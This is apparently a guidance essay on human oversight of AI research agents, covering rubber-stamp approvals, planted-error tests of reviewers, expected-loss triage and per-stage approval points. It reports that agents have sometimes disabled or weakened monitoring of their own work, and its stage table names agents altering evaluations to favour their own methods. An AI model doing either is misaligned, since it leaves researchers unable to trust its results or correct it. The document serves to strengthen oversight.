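Agents have sometimes weakened or switched off the monitoring of their own work, so a monitor should run where the agent can't change it.

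### Approval without scrutiny

An approval point makes the agent wait for a person's decision, but the person may decide without thinking. If an agent asks permission for 400 actions a day, spending 30 seconds on each request would take more than three hours, and 30 seconds is rarely enough to understand a change to a program. If one request in 200 is harmful, a person who approves everything without reading will be right 99.5% of the time, so they won't learn from experience to check more carefully.

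Passi and Singh note that people become complacent with a system that usually works, so a very reliable agent may be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume and speed of agents' output force reviewers either to approve work without scrutiny or to hand the review to more agents. They quote a frontier AI company's warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

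The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that requiring approval for every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in avoiding such requirements, but reviewers' limited time is a reason to agree. People who spend half an hour on each of a few approvals are likely to catch more problems than people who glance at hundreds.

The way an agent asks for approval also affects the answer. A request like "The new method improves accuracy by 3%. Continue to the full-scale run?" encourages the researcher to say yes. The agent should show the evidence for and against continuing, the cost, what it can't undo and at least one alternative. The researcher can look at the results and write down a decision before seeing what the agent recommends. Any difference between the two gives the researcher something specific to investigate. If they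 always agree, the researcher may be judging well or may have learned to predict what the agent will recommend, and only a test can show which.

### Planted errors

One such test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. The US Transportation Security Administration already does this by adding fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays and measuring how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories likewise have to analyze samples whose correct results only the evaluators know.

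Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to do the same with flaws such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. Apollo Research has already tested automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who follow them. The whole chain needs testing because the detection rates of its stages multiply. If an automated reviewer sends 90% of planted flaws to a human reviewer, who recognises 80% of those, the chain catches only 72%.

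A research group can test its reviewers on a small scale by planting errors in the work they check. A colleague might move a few test examples into the training data, swap two column labels, or attach a real citation to a claim it doesn't support. The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors and eight real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the eight are about 80% of the total, so about two of roughly ten real errors remain.

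That assumption is the method's main weakness. People plant errors they can imagine, and the worst real errors may be ones nobody has thought of. Reviewers who suspect a test also look harder than usual, so the result probably overstates how well they normally do. Twenty errors is also a small sample, so a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%.

Planted errors can cause damage if someone forgets to remove them, so the colleague should keep a list of them, plant them only in a copy of the project, and never put them in anything that controls equipment or leaves the group. Even with these limits, a bad score is informative, because a reviewer who misses half of some fairly obvious planted errors is unlikely to be catching the subtle ones.

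### Where to spend attention

Since a researcher can't check everything, they should give most attention to errors that would do serious harm, would be hard to reverse and would probably go unnoticed. A rough score is:

expected loss = p × u × H

Here p is the chance of the error, u is the chance that nothing else catches it in time, and H is the harm, measured in days of work and including the cost of putting things right. The numbers in this example are guesses for an imaginary machine-learning project, but a researcher could make similar ones in a few minutes:

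| Possible error | p | u | H (days) | Expected loss (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluation favours the new method | 5% | 80% | 60 | 2.4 |
| A bug makes a good idea look bad | 30% | 90% | 2 | 0.54 |
| The agent deletes the only copy of the raw data | 0.1% | 100% | 200 | 0.2 |
| A training run crashes | 50% | 1% | 1 | 0.005 |

A crash is by far the most likely of these errors, but it deserves the least attention because the agent will almost certainly notice it. An unfair evaluation is much less likely, but it could ruin the whole project without anyone noticing. If reading the evaluation code for an hour would catch most such faults, it is one of the best ways to use that hour.

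Watching an agent for a one-in-a-thousand event like the data deletion wastes time, while setting up a backup and read-only permissions takes a few minutes and removes almost all of the risk. A researcher should check whether software can prevent an error before watching for it.

When to check an action also depends on whether it can be undone. An agent can edit its own copy of the code freely, because the researcher can restore an earlier version after an audit. A person needs to approve irreversible actions beforehand, such as using up a rare sample, sending confidential data outside the group, publishing a result or opening the hidden test data.

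These guesses will sometimes be wrong, particularly about which errors go unnoticed, so a researcher should spend part of their checking time, perhaps a tenth, on results picked at random. This can reveal a kind of failure they had not thought of. Finding no errors in 20 random results gives only limited reassurance, though, because the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Applied to each stage of a project, the rule gives something like this:

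| Stage | Agent's work | Typical failure | Human check | Approval point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | Turns the brief into a plan | Plans to answer a slightly different question | Compare the measure, baseline and stopping rule with the brief | Before the first run |
| Literature and hypotheses | Searches, summarises and ranks ideas | Misses contrary evidence or earlier work | Read the sources behind the key claims and search for evidence against them | Before committing serious time or money to a hypothesis |
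| Computational experiments | Writes code, runs it and compares variants | Changes the evaluation in a way that favours its own method | Compare the winning code with the original and rerun it on hidden data | Before changing the evaluation, raising the budget or opening the test data |
| Data analysis | Cleans data, fits models and draws plots | Averages over the wrong units or drops data without good reason | Inspect the table of individual subjects and the list of exclusions | Before departing from the planned analysis |
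| Laboratory work | Writes protocols and sends instructions to robots | Leaves out a step or keeps a wrong default setting | Have someone who has done the procedure read the exact instructions | Before using materials or starting equipment |
| Checking | Reruns code and tests claims | Repeats the original agent's mistake | Test the main result with independent code or new data | Before building further work on the result |
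| Writing up | Drafts text and figures | Claims more than the data support | Trace each main claim to its evidence and revise the abstract and conclusion | Before submitting or posting the paper |

Most projects need only some of the approval points in the table, and a low-risk project can combine them. A student testing ideas on a small public dataset might approve the plan and the final claims and let the agent work on its own in between. A project with patient data or dangerous chemicals needs more approval points than the table gives, and people from outside the research group should decide some of them.

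The number of agents should also depend on how much the researcher can check. If agents finish 40 experiments a day and the researcher can properly check ten, 150 unchecked results will pile up in a five-day week. A program can discard the ones that fail simple tests, and the researcher can keep some of the rest as unverified leads. If the backlog of important results still grows, the researcher should start fewer runs until the checking catches up.
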